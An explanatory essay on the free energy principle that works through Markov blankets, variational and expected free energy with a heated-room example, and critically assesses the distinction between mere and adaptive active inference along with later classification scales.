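# Mere and adaptive active inference: how to place a system on the scale of self-evidencing

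## Free energy, Markov blankets and self-evidencing

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that keep their form relate to their surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced it about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain, and has since extended it to cells, whole organisms and physical systems in general. According to the principle, one can describe anything that persists as though it were inferring what goes on around it and acting to stay within its typical conditions. Active inference refers to perception and action under this description, and also to a family of computer models that use the same mathematics.

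The description covers both a person planning a journey and a swinging pendulum. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) therefore separated "mere" from "adaptive" active inference in *The Markov blankets of life*. Roughly, mere systems only fit the description, while adaptive systems select among actions by modelling what each would lead to. Applying that distinction to a thermostat or a software agent requires some vocabulary, mostly from statistics.

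### Four kinds of state

The variables in and around a single cell can be sorted into four kinds of state. The chemistry inside the cell makes up the internal states, and the surrounding fluid, with its nutrients and poisons, makes up the external states. Between them are sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) counts the cell membrane as sensory and the actin filaments beneath it, part of the cell's internal scaffolding, as active. Influence runs in a loop from external to sensory to internal to active states, then back to external states. Internal states do not directly alter sensory states, and external states do not directly alter active states.

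The sensory and active states together form the cell's Markov blanket, the set of states that separates the internal states from the outside. The separation is statistical. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* writes it as a condition on probabilities, with η for external states, μ for internal states and b for the blanket:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Sugar outside a cell and metabolism inside it rise and fall together, but all of this correlation passes through the cell's Markov blanket, which consists of its membrane and filaments. Someone who already knew the exact state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the metabolism by measuring the sugar.

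Some things lack a blanket, such as Friston's example of a candle flame, where the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost as soon as it forms. Having a blanket is also not enough to justify interpreting a system's internal states as inferring anything. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026), a computational study of chemical spots that copy themselves, lists the further requirement that, given the blanket, a smooth map must relate the average internal state to the average external state. Without such a map, there would be no reason to treat the internal states as standing for anything outside.

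### Surprisal and variational free energy

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes, and sometimes the system's own actions, produce what the system senses. In the simplest case it is a table giving the joint probability of each hidden state and each observation. *Free energy* (Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff, 2022) uses the example of a cat that may be in the kitchen or the bedroom and that either meows or purrs. A heated room works equally well as an example and can be reused when actions are introduced.

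Suppose that, under the model, the room is warm with probability 0.8, and a sensor reads "warm" with probability 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.2 if it is cold. The probability of a "warm" reading is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and that of a "cold" reading is 0.24. Statisticians call each of these probabilities the evidence that the reading provides for the model. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the evidence, so it falls as the evidence rises. It is −ln 0.76 = 0.27 for "warm" and −ln 0.24 = 1.43 for "cold", measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

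Surprisal depends on the model. If a cold store's model gives warmth a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same "cold" reading has a surprisal of only 0.42. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) gives the example of being on dry land, which is highly surprising for a fish but ordinary for a land animal.

With two hidden states the evidence takes one line of arithmetic. For an organism it would take a sum over every state its world could be in, which is out of reach. Variational free energy gets round this. Let q(s) be the system's current belief about the hidden state s, where "belief" means only a probability distribution that the internal states encode, conscious or otherwise. For an observation o, the variational free energy is

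F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's belief is from the true posterior (the belief that Bayes' rule would give). The second is the surprisal. The divergence is never negative, so F can never be lower than the surprisal. A system can compute F even if it cannot compute the surprisal, and therefore cannot compute the posterior either, because the two terms add up to the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(s, o), which needs only the belief and the model's joint table. Mann and colleagues stress this, and it is the reason for using free energy.

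In the room, everything is small enough to check:

| Reading | Surprisal | F if belief stays at 0.8 | Posterior that the room is warm | F at the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| "cold" | 1.43 | 1.89 | 0.33 | 1.43 |

After a "warm" reading, a system that keeps its belief at 0.8 has a free energy of 0.41, of which 0.13 is gap. Moving the belief to 0.95 closes the gap and brings free energy down to the surprisal. After a "cold" reading, the same kind of revision lowers free energy from 1.89 to 1.43. No belief about the room will lower it further, because the remaining 1.43 is the surprisal of the reading. To go lower, the system needs a different reading. It can turn on a heater, and the next "warm" reading will have a surprisal of 0.27. Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish perception and action in this way. Perception changes internal states and can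 only shrink the gap, while action changes what the system senses and so changes the surprisal.

As a forecast, the figure of 0.8 in this example gives no reason to heat the room; a good forecaster would lower the figure if the room stayed cold. It supports heating only if it also serves as a target. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that active inference is unusual in treating one distribution as a measure of both probabilities and preferences. For organisms, the usual defence is that the states in which a creature typically finds itself are mostly the ones in which it can survive. The defence is less obvious for artefacts, and somebody has to explain where the target came from.

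Free energy can also be written as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the distance the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the reading. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the corresponding split for surprisal. Moving the belief from 0.8 to 0.95 after a "warm" reading adds 0.09 of complexity and reduces the misfit, or negative accuracy, from 0.41 to 0.18. Free energy is therefore 0.09 + 0.18, which is again 0.27.

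### Self-evidencing

In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, calls what such a system does self-evidencing. He borrows the term from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence for it. Suppose you see a footprint in the snow outside your window and conclude that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. This circularity is harmless until somebody suggests that hoaxers made the print, because you cannot then use the burglar hypothesis to defend the evidence on which it rests.

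Hohwy treats the whole agent as the hypothesis. A model gains evidence by continuing to account for its input, so if the agent is such a model, its input is evidence for its own existence. The agent can also seek evidence actively, as when someone who suspects a burglar goes to the window to look for prints. Self-evidencing means acting and updating so that one's observations count as evidence for the model one embodies, and therefore for one's continued existence.

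In *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026), Hohwy explains that the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers in the first instance to the circle of explanation and evidence and does not imply self-awareness. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, he applies the term to all self-organising systems, conscious or not. He also holds that the notion is a priori, a consequence of what it is for such a system to exist, so it makes no sense to say that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not. If he is right, classifying these systems requires asking how each one self-evidences, since all of them do.

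The word "model" calls for similar caution. Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that an organism is a model of its niche, rather than merely having one. Their example is a fish, whose physiology can be treated as a model of the fluid dynamics of the water it lives in. They say explicitly that this requires no inner representation of the water. That makes the claim easier to accept but also much weaker, since a well-shaped body is enough to satisfy it. Evidence that a system embodies a model of its surroundings is therefore not yet evidence that it contains a model of what its own actions would cause.

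Fitting the mathematics also does not show that a system carries out the computation. Corcoran and colleagues make this point, and leave open whether the principle is a useful way of predicting behaviour or a claim about what goes on inside the system. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston writes that the brain looks "as if" it made sense of its inputs, and takes the phrase to mark a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations.

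### Policies and expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation already made. A system that chooses between actions needs a score for observations it has not made yet and may never make, depending on which action it chooses.

A policy is an action or sequence of actions that a system could take. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, warn that reinforcement learning uses the word differently; there it usually means a rule that assigns actions to situations. The expected free energy of a policy π, written G(π), combines how unwanted the policy's predicted outcomes are with how much it is predicted to teach. It has two standard forms:

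G(π) = risk + ambiguity

G(π) = expected cost − expected information gain

Risk is the divergence between the observations predicted under the policy, q(o | π), and a distribution of preferred observations, p(o | C). Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the system would observe even if it knew the hidden state; a poor sensor makes for high ambiguity. Expected cost is the average of −ln p(o | C) over the predicted observations. Expected information gain is the average distance that those observations would move the system's beliefs about hidden states. In symbols:

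G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ p(o | C)] + E[H(p(o | s))]

G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[KL[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)]]

Here E is an average over what is predicted to happen under the policy, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The forms agree because information gain is the total uncertainty about the coming observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if the state were known. They agree only when the posteriors are exact. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove the two forms equal, whereas *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the information-gain form only as a bound.

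In the room example, after a "cold" reading, the system believes with probability one third that the room is warm. Its preferred distribution is 0.9 "warm" readings and 0.1 "cold" ones. It can wait, which leaves the room as it is, or heat the room, which makes it warm for certain.

| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected cost | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.24 | 1.11 |
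| Heat | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Another reading would help the system determine whether the room is really cold, but that information would not make up for the cold readings it would probably get while waiting, so heating is the better choice. Heating has zero risk even though one reading in ten will still be "cold", because risk measures the mismatch between the predicted readings and the preferred distribution, which also specifies one cold reading in ten.

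Systems use these scores in different ways. In *EcoNet* (2025), a simulated controller for household energy, the agent takes the policy with the lowest expected free energy. Van Oostrum and colleagues describe an agent that instead samples a policy, with lower scores given a higher probability. In the room, it would heat about 69 per cent of the time. They also work through a maze with a reward in one arm, a loss in the other, and a cue in a third place that shows which arm holds the reward. At the start, the agent is somewhat more likely to visit the cue first (about 0.30) than to enter either arm (about 0.27 each). Once it has seen the cue, it has nothing left to learn, so information gain falls to zero and it most probably heads for the reward.

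Variational and expected free energy have corresponding terms. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) pairs complexity with risk and accuracy with ambiguity, but treats the two free energies as different kinds of quantity, with variational free energy evaluating a belief and expected free energy evaluating a path into the future. We therefore can't infer from a system's low variational free energy whether it computes expected free energy. A system might also look ahead well using some other score. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, handles perception and action with a single divergence and does not use expected free energy.

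### The problem of breadth

Friston originally argued that living things must minimise free energy because otherwise they would fall apart. In *Life as we know it* he reversed the argument, claiming that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". This removes a near-tautology about organisms but extends the claim to almost everything else. Kirchhoff and colleagues concede that the description applies to coupled pendulums as well as to animals. In 2021 Raja and colleagues coined the phrase "Markov blanket trick" for drawing a blanket around a system after the fact and then redescribing whatever it does as inference, which, they argued, makes the claims hard to falsify. Even if one rejects that charge, a description that fits a pendulum may be too broad to explain what makes an organism autonomous, a difficulty that Kirchhoff and colleagues raise against their own framework.

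## The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference

To address the problem of breadth, Kirchhoff and colleagues keep the description but divide the systems that fit it into two classes. They hold that pendulums and animals both engage in active inference, but only animals engage in the adaptive kind. Their argument begins with the example of two clocks.

### Two clocks on a beam

In the seventeenth century the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step. Each pendulum pushes the beam slightly as it swings, and the beam passes the push on to the other pendulum. If someone clamps the beam, the clocks no longer synchronise. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a Markov blanket between the pendulums, and each pendulum as a generative model of the other.

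Their case for calling this inference rests on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose somebody checks at a random moment whether each pendulum is left or right of centre. If the clocks run independently, seeing one pendulum doesn't help in guessing which side the other is on, and the mutual information is zero. If they are perfectly synchronised, seeing one pendulum is enough to know which side the other is on, and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum when each pendulum has two possible positions. In this sense, the authors write, the pendulums are "effectively obliged to actively infer each other", which they call mere active inference.

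High mutual information supports only a weak sense of "inference". Two clocks in different cities that follow the same radio signal also have high mutual information, though neither affects the other. The measure shows only that an observer could work out the state of one clock from the state of the other. The sense of "active" is weaker still. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that they use "sensory" and "active" very broadly here, with position as the active state and velocity as the sensory one. They explain in an endnote that one body's position can affect another's velocity, through forces, but cannot directly affect the other's position. This gives the required pattern of influence, but almost any collection of moving bodies would have the same pattern.

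Even in the most famous case, Huygens's clocks, it is doubtful that the beam connecting them is a Markov blanket. Knowing the state of a Markov blanket should make the two pendulums independent. But the clocks settled into swinging in opposite directions, so their pushes on the beam nearly cancelled out and left it almost still. The beam's state at any instant therefore gives us very little information about either pendulum, and even when we know it, we can still infer one pendulum's position from the other's.

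### The argument for a second class

The rest of the 2018 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything with a Markov blanket fits the description of active inference, so pendulums fit it.
2. Pendulums cannot change how they relate to their surroundings, because their motion forms a Markov chain, in which what happens next depends only on the present state.
3. Organisms have to keep variables such as body temperature within limits, and to correct disturbances over several time scales.
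4. To do this, an organism must have a generative model with temporal depth, meaning one that covers how things will unfold as well as how they are now.
5. With such a model, it can consider several courses of action and select the one with the least expected free energy.
6. Organisms therefore do something that pendulums cannot, and this is adaptive active inference.

Kirchhoff, the lead author, put the distinction more bluntly in *Hierarchical Markov blankets and adaptive active inference* (2018), a short commentary on a paper that had found Markov blankets in both cells and nodes of the World Wide Web. He wrote that a system capable only of mere active inference "cannot sample over counterfactual outcomes of its own actions", meaning it cannot represent what would happen if it acted differently. He added that this ability is "arguably" essential to life. The joint paper uses "must" at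 step 4, without that hedge.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 4, and both have problems. It helps to know first what the adaptive class requires, because the argument groups several capacities together.

### Memory, prediction, comparison and selection

Quite ordinary devices have one of these capacities without the rest:

| Capacity | A device that has it | What the device lacks |
|---|---|---|
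| Memory | An hour meter on an engine | Any forecast |
| Prediction | A tide clock | Actions to choose between |
| Comparison of alternatives | A route planner that lists three journey times | Control over which route the driver takes |
| Selection | A coin sorter | Any prediction of what follows from using each chute |

To count as adaptive, a system must predict an outcome for each of several actions and choose among them based on those predictions. Kirchhoff and colleagues come closest to this criterion when they attribute autonomy to systems whose active states depend on beliefs about the consequences of action. A coin sorter "selects" a chute without making such predictions, so it doesn't belong in the same class as an animal. Adding an hour meter and a tide clock would give it a record of the past and a prediction of the future, but neither would affect which chute it selects. Memory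 has only a supporting role. A program that plays noughts and crosses by simulating each move needs no record of earlier moves, because the board already shows everything relevant.

The authors illustrate the adaptive class with imaginary pendulums that can jump from beam to beam. They suggest that these pendulums would look for beams whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum out of sight, much as people look at a face for a smile or a frown. To do so, each pendulum would need a generative model that included other pendulums hanging from beams.

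A pendulum could be fitted with a catch that releases whenever its beam has been still for a minute and then grips the next beam along. It would end up alongside other pendulums without predicting anything. It changes its own relation to its surroundings, which is how the paper first introduces the adaptive class. But it doesn't select among actions by the free energy expected under each, which the paper later calls the key difference between mere and adaptive active inference. A simple mechanism can therefore meet the first criterion while failing the second.

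*Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021), which shares an author with the 2018 paper, extends mere active inference to pebbles, whose sensory states would include surface pressure and temperature and whose active states would include the release of heat. It calls the modulation of sensorimotor coupling "merely a (contingent) feature" of an autonomous system and defines autonomy instead by a self-maintaining organisation. This separates adaptive active inference from autonomy, whereas the 2018 paper used one to explain the other.

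Strictly, the definition also requires the system to compare actions by their expected free energy. A planner that compared actions by predicted profit alone, with no credit for information, would not meet this requirement. The contrast with pendulums holds either way, since a pendulum does not compare actions.

### The Markov-chain argument

According to step 2, pendulums are stuck in the present because their motion forms a Markov chain. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe such a system as "enslaved" by its here-and-now, and Kirchhoff repeats the claim in his commentary. But the present state of a Markov chain can include a record of the past. The claim sounds plausible because Markov chains are often described as having no memory.

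Take a heated room with a controller that turns the heater on only after two "cold" readings in a row. Assume that the chance of a "warm" reading next depends only on the latest reading and on whether the heater is on. Someone who knows just that the latest reading was "cold" cannot tell what the heater is doing, so the readings by themselves do not form a Markov chain. If the state includes the previous reading as well, they do:

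| Previous and latest reading | Heater | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| warm, warm | off | warm, warm; or warm, cold |
| warm, cold | off | cold, warm; or cold, cold |
| cold, warm | off | warm, warm; or warm, cold |
| cold, cold | on | cold, warm; or cold, cold |

The present row now contains everything from the past that matters. A controller that stored ten readings would need 1,024 rows, but it would still be a Markov chain, as would one with any finite memory. Conversely, a pendulum described by its position alone is not a Markov process, because the position does not show which way it is moving. Adding the velocity makes it one. Whether a system has the Markov property therefore depends partly on the variables used to describe it.

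An agent that plans a hundred moves ahead can still be a Markov chain. When a computer compares three routes, for example, its memory at any moment holds the map, the predicted journey times and the point it has reached in the calculation. Its next step depends only on those contents and on whatever input arrives.

If Markov dynamics ruled out autonomy, that would also create a difficulty inside the theory, because nothing it describes with such dynamics could be autonomous, including organisms. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* assumes Markov dynamics for everything the principle covers. It starts from a Langevin equation, in which the rate of change of a system's states is a function of its current states plus random fluctuations. The fluctuations are white noise, meaning that earlier ones give no information about later ones, so the system has the continuous-time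 version of the Markov property.

Kirchhoff and colleagues also say that a Markov chain has no reciprocal influences or loops. Their two pendulums do push each other, but the chain runs over successive moments, so each pendulum's state affects the other's a moment later and nothing affects its own past. The same is true of two people having a conversation, so the absence of loops doesn't separate mere from adaptive active inference.

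So the Markov property cannot separate the two classes. The distinction can still be made without it, because it depends on what the present state contains. A pendulum's state consists of a position and a velocity, while a planner's state includes predictions for actions that it has not taken and may never take.

### From staying alive to looking ahead

Step 4 is the claim that an organism could not keep itself within bounds without a temporally deep model. The main example is a riverbank. For an animal that cannot swim, the bank separates conditions it can survive from conditions it cannot. The animal can move towards the edge or keep away, but it cannot sample drowning in advance. On this argument, it must therefore have beliefs about what each movement would lead to.

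They then retell the story over several generations. A creature with no prior beliefs about water comes to a river. Entering would resolve its uncertainty about what happens there, so the river's novelty attracts it. The creature goes in and drowns. After a few generations of natural selection, its kind keep a safe distance, in line with a prior belief that creatures like them are not found in water.

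Suppose the first creature has no preference between being wet and being dry, so each has a preferred probability of 0.5. Staying back and wading in then have the same expected surprisal, −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats. If wading in provides any information, it has the lower expected free energy, and the creature wades in. Now suppose a descendant has a preferred probability of 0.99 for being dry. Its expected surprisal is 0.01 nats if it stays back and 4.61 nats if it wades in. Wading in would have to provide about 4.6 nats of information to be worthwhile, but the answer to a yes-or-no question can provide at most 0.69 nats.

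The second version of the story weakens the case for step 4. If selection can give the descendants a strong preference for dry land, it can also give them a reflex to back away from running water. Both kinds of animal would keep the same distance from the bank, but only the first would be predicting anything. The animal that drowns in the story also does so while weighing up what it might learn.

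The paper also changes what it means by "model". It first cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, taking "model" in the weak sense in which a fish's body is a model of water. In the riverbank example, it requires a model of future states that depend on how the animal acts. Staying alive may well require a model in the weak sense, but it doesn't follow that it requires a model of those future states.

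Step 5 also does not follow from step 4 as directly as the paper suggests. The paper states that temporal depth "implies" the ability to sample among options, but a tide clock or a weather model can represent the future in some detail without having any options.

Survival can provide evidence of foresight, but how much depends on how well simpler mechanisms would have done. Suppose that, in a stable habitat, animals with fixed reflexes have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a season and animals that look ahead have a 95 per cent chance. Finding one alive then favours foresight by a factor of only 1.06. If the river changes course every week, and the chance of survival falls to 10 per cent with reflexes but stays at 95 per cent with foresight, the same observation favours foresight by a factor of 9.5. Step 4 is therefore more convincing as a claim about creatures in changeable surroundings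 than about life in general.

### Why adaptive inference would aim at mere inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that organisms differ from pendulums, but then say that the "ultimate endgame" of adaptive active inference is to become a Huygens' pendulum, which they acknowledge is counterintuitive. Their example is the sea squirt, a marine animal that swims as a larva, attaches itself to a suitable surface and then "eats its own brain".

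The claim makes sense in terms of expected free energy. If an agent settles in, or builds, a perfectly predictable world, it has nothing left to learn from any policy. If one policy also reliably brings about the preferred outcomes, that policy will always have the lowest expected free energy. A fixed response would then produce the same behaviour with fewer resources, and the animal would not need the machinery for comparing policies. In the heated room, the equivalent would be weather so constant that the heater could stay at one setting for ever.

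The authors suggest that humans have not reached this state probably because our world contains other people, whose own deep models make them hard to predict. They do not test this conjecture.

The sea squirt is an awkward example because the adult is alive. If it has switched to mere active inference, an organism can persist without the capacity that is necessary according to step 4. One could reply that the adult never completes the change, because it still pumps water, keeps a small nerve centre and contracts when touched. But none of these obviously involves comparing the predicted results of different actions, so the reply needs evidence that is missing from the paper.

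A system can move from one class to the other during its life, as the sea squirt does, so a verdict on the larva need not hold for the adult. Losing a capacity is also different from having no occasion to use it. A commuter who takes the same road every morning without considering any other may look as regular as a pendulum, but will start comparing routes as soon as the road closes. The adult sea squirt can no longer compare alternatives, even if its rock turns out to be a bad one.

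### The 2022 restatement

Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, who both co-wrote the 2018 paper, returned to the distinction with Froese in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). They ask how engineers might build artificial agents that are the source of their own values and goals, and whether the free energy principle could help. They write that mere active inference lets a scientist describe pendulums as inferring one another's hidden states, but "this is only a description". They add that such systems cannot actively change their relation to their environment. Their definition of adaptive active inference is essentially the same as in the 2018 paper.

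They also give more attention to exploration than the 2018 paper did. Unlike a pendulum, an adaptive agent explores even when doing so temporarily raises its uncertainty, for the sake of what it learns in the longer run.

The remark about description changes the emphasis, since in 2018 the clocks were "obliged" to infer each other, whereas in 2022 the inference is part of the scientist's account of them. Kiverstein and colleagues do not extend this treatment to the whole theory. They reject the view that the free energy principle is merely an instrument for predicting behaviour, and hope to use it to represent a real property of agents. They also reject what they call the literalist fallacy of assuming that every property of a model must be present in the thing modelled. They hold that a good model can be idealised and still be true to its target.

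This makes the distinction clearer but harder to apply, because a system can be described as selecting the policy with the least expected free energy even if it makes no such comparison. Someone could assign a coin sorter a strong preference for pennies in the penny chute, calculate the expected free energy of each chute, and find that the machine always "chooses" the lowest, although nothing in the sorter corresponds to the calculation. Placing a system in the adaptive class therefore requires evidence that it contains predictions for alternative actions and that these predictions affect what it does. Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate the class with a simulated bacterium, where the programmers wrote the comparison into the code. They also concede that most active inference models so far have started from a fixed list of policies, so even there the modeller supplies the options.

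History comes up again in this paper, in a better argument than the one about Markov chains. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, had objected that the free energy principle assumes a system that settles into a steady pattern of states and is eventually unaffected by its past. They argue that adaptivity, as enactive theorists understand it, changes which states are possible for the organism and sometimes even which variables are needed to describe it. One of their examples is an infant moving from crawling to walking. A deep temporal model of the muscle sequences used in crawling can represent patterns at several time scales, but it does not by itself generate the new sequences needed for walking. At most it can track them once they have become fairly stable.

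Including the past in the present state, as with the two readings of the room controller, does not answer this objection, because it requires listing in advance everything the system might need to remember. Di Paolo and colleagues deny that such a list exists for living things. But their objection applies to steady-state models of adaptive agents as much as to models of pendulums, so it is a reason to doubt the framework and does not help distinguish mere from adaptive active inference within it.

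Kiverstein and colleagues replied that past interactions are indeed irrelevant to describing how pendulums synchronise, but "less obviously" so for adaptive agents. They argued that an agent that balances exploring against exploiting what it knows would have to move between temporary patterns of activity without settling permanently into any, and that its path through them would depend on its history. Dependence on history does not by itself distinguish adaptive agents, since the state of a magnetised needle also depends on its past. Kiverstein and colleagues needed to show that adaptive active inference produces the kind of change their critics describe, and they acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built formal models that would do so.

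## Choosing between two classes and finer scales

The two-class version puts a pendulum in the same class as an animal that wakes before dawn out of habit, as long as the animal never compares one action with another. Most people who classify systems would want to distinguish them. Since 2018, active inference researchers have proposed several finer scales, which do not all measure the same property. A system can rank high on one and low on another, so anyone reporting a system's place has to name the scale.

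### Three versions of one creature

Corcoran and colleagues build their scale from three models of an imaginary single-celled creature resembling the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each version can run (keep swimming in the same direction) or tumble (turn at random and set off again).

The minimal version always expects to find nutrient at its receptors. Missing nutrient produces a prediction error, which the creature compares with the error from the previous sample. It runs if the error has fallen and tumbles if it has risen. With successive errors of 5, 4 and 4.2, it would run and then tumble, even if the rise was a chance fluctuation in a rich stream of food. It has no record from before the previous sample against which to judge the rise, and Corcoran and colleagues describe it as "locked in a perpetual present". It also cannot tell one nutrient from another, but this is no handicap if all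 of them are equally nourishing, because finer discrimination would use energy and bring no benefit.

The hierarchical version adds an internal clock and a slower level of processing. Suppose the water thickens as it cools at night, so swimming takes more energy. At first the creature treats the extra energy use as a sign that it is heading the wrong way, and tumbles more often. But over many nights, its energy use rises at the same phase of the clock whichever way it swims. It comes to schedule its energy-intensive chemistry for the warm hours and begins to slow down before the water cools. On an unusually cold morning it becomes active at the usual time and wastes some energy, but on most days following the schedule works better than reacting to each change in temperature. It copes badly with sudden, lasting change, such as a move from a European winter to an Australasian summer, because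 it can only adjust slowly.

The counterfactual version predicts what it would sense if it ran and what it would sense if it tumbled, and it can do this under different assumptions about the world. Suppose strong sunlight dries up patches of food, which makes tumbling to a new place riskier in a bright world than in a dim one. The creature can work through both cases, judge which world is more like its own, and choose accordingly. It can also act simply to find out which world it is in. This is selection by expected free energy, and Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for creatures that can do it.

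The hierarchical creature is the main gain over the two-class version. It keeps itself within bounds over several time scales by using a model of how things will unfold, which is what Kirchhoff and colleagues required of organisms, but it never compares the results of two actions. Corcoran and colleagues call the layering of fast and slow processes parametric depth, and the ability to follow out the consequences of an action temporal or counterfactual depth. The hierarchical creature is therefore, like the tide clock, a counterexample to the 2018 paper's inference that a system that models the future also samples options.

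Corcoran and colleagues also consider a creature that never acts on its surroundings and only adjusts its own chemistry. When food becomes scarce, it slows its metabolism, and eventually it starves. They grant that it might survive in a perfectly constant niche, but deny that it would be an adaptive system. They add that the story of the sea squirt eating its own brain, an example used by Kirchhoff and colleagues, is exaggerated.

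Corcoran and colleagues present the boundary of cognition as a difference in kind, and the richness of counterfactual processing beyond it as a matter of degree. The case for a difference in kind is fairly good, because the hierarchical creature could have separate habits for a thousand conditions, such as sunny and cloudy mornings, and still have no prediction for an action it had never tried. But a creature that compared two actions once a day, one second ahead, would be on the cognitive side of the boundary and would hardly behave differently from a creature just on the other side. Corcoran and colleagues also say that a single graded dimension would be the better option if sophisticated cognition turns out to emerge gradually as regulation becomes more layered.

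They do not tie the boundary to particular species. A bacterium would belong to the cognitive class if there were evidence that it seeks out information to plan its movements, but not if simpler mechanisms, such as pooling several signals or elementary learning, explained the same behaviour.

### Ordinary and strange particles

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) classifies systems, which it calls particles, by how their parts influence one another. A particle is anything with internal states behind a Markov blanket, provided that the most likely course of those states encodes a belief about what happens outside. Each state changes according to a flow, a rule giving its rate of change, plus random fluctuations.

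An active particle has active states and an inert particle has none. An inert particle might be inferring something, but nobody outside could find out. The interior of a black hole is one suggested example. A conservative particle is an active one whose own states fluctuate so little that it always follows its most probable path, whereas random fluctuations push a dissipative particle off that path. Large objects tend towards the conservative kind because their small fluctuations average out.

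The last distinction is between ordinary and strange particles. A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. With s for sensory, a for active and μ for internal states, the condition on the flow of the internal states is

f_μ(s, a, μ) = f_μ(s, μ)

The rule no longer includes the action a. Information about the particle's actions can reach its internal states only through its senses, so the particle must infer its own actions along with other hidden causes, such as the weather and the food supply. The definition therefore also requires the internal states to encode a joint belief about external and active states. In an example from Friston and colleagues, a fish appears to an observer to be searching for food, but the fish "believes" only that the water carries it along in a way that brings food to its mouth, and its movements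 make this belief come true.

There are several reasons not to equate strange particles with adaptive active inference, even though it has been suggested that they may be apt for describing sentient behaviour and planning.

The paper proves that one can describe the most likely behaviour of any conservative particle as though the particle minimised expected free energy, whether or not it is strange. That result concerns how probable each path is and doesn't require the particle to evaluate alternatives. If such a description were proof of adaptive active inference, almost every large object with active states would qualify.

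The condition on the flow also depends on wiring details that have little to do with foresight. Many older wall thermostats contain a small resistor that warms the temperature-sensitive strip while the heating is on, so that the heating stops before the room gets too hot. A thermostat without the resistor meets the condition, though it controls the temperature less well. One with the resistor meets it if the strip counts as a sensor, but fails if the strip counts as an internal state, because the thermostat's action then affects an internal state directly.

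Finally, the paper is "deliberately vague" about the period over which expected free energy applies, so that the same mathematics can cover a short-sighted reflex such as swimming towards food and a far-sighted behaviour such as curiosity. In one simulation, an agent looks at a picture of a face while holding three hypotheses, that it is upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, each to the place where it expects to learn most, and avoids the place it has just looked at. This agent evaluates alternatives, but a strange particle with a very short horizon might only react, so strange particles can fall on either side of Corcoran and colleagues' boundary.

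Friston and colleagues hope that analysing recorded time series could show where molecules, mice and people belong. They also write that internal states are inaccessible by construction, and cite the complete class theorem, according to which any behaviour is optimal under some combination of preferences and prior beliefs. The difficulty with the coin sorter is therefore general.

A later paper, *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (Da Costa and Sandved-Smith, 2024), adds another level to the typology. It separates cognitive particles, which have beliefs about the world, from metacognitive ones, which also have beliefs about some of their own beliefs. The fish in the example infers its movements but does not infer that it produces them. According to *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), a metacognitive particle can make that further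 inference, and the strength of its sense of agency is the mutual information it believes exists between its lower-level internal states and its actions. If it decides between two equally likely actions and believes that its body always carries out the decision, it scores 0.69 nats on this measure. The score is 0.37 if it believes this happens nine times in ten, and zero if it believes that decisions make no difference. The measure is graded. It is also subjective, so a particle that is wrong about its influence could still score highly.

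### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

The third scale classifies behaviour by the rule that selects it. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) define reactive behaviour as acting to realise predicted sensations without anticipating what the action will lead to, as in a reflex or keeping a variable at its set point. In sentient behaviour, the system selects actions by their predicted sensory consequences. In intentional behaviour, it also works towards a particular end state. These terms are technical, and the paper leaves open whether anything in this mathematics amounts to feeling.

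For an action u, the selection rules are

sentient: P(u) = σ(−G)

intentional: P(u) = σ(−G − H)

G is the expected free energy, and σ is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. H is a penalty on actions that lead away from the intended state. To calculate it, the agent works backward from the intended state. It marks every state from which it could get there in one move, then every state from which it could reach one of those in one move, and so on until it marks its present state. This gives the length of the shortest route. Actions that lead to a state not on a route of that length get a large penalty. The authors call this procedure inductive planning, after the older method of backward induction.

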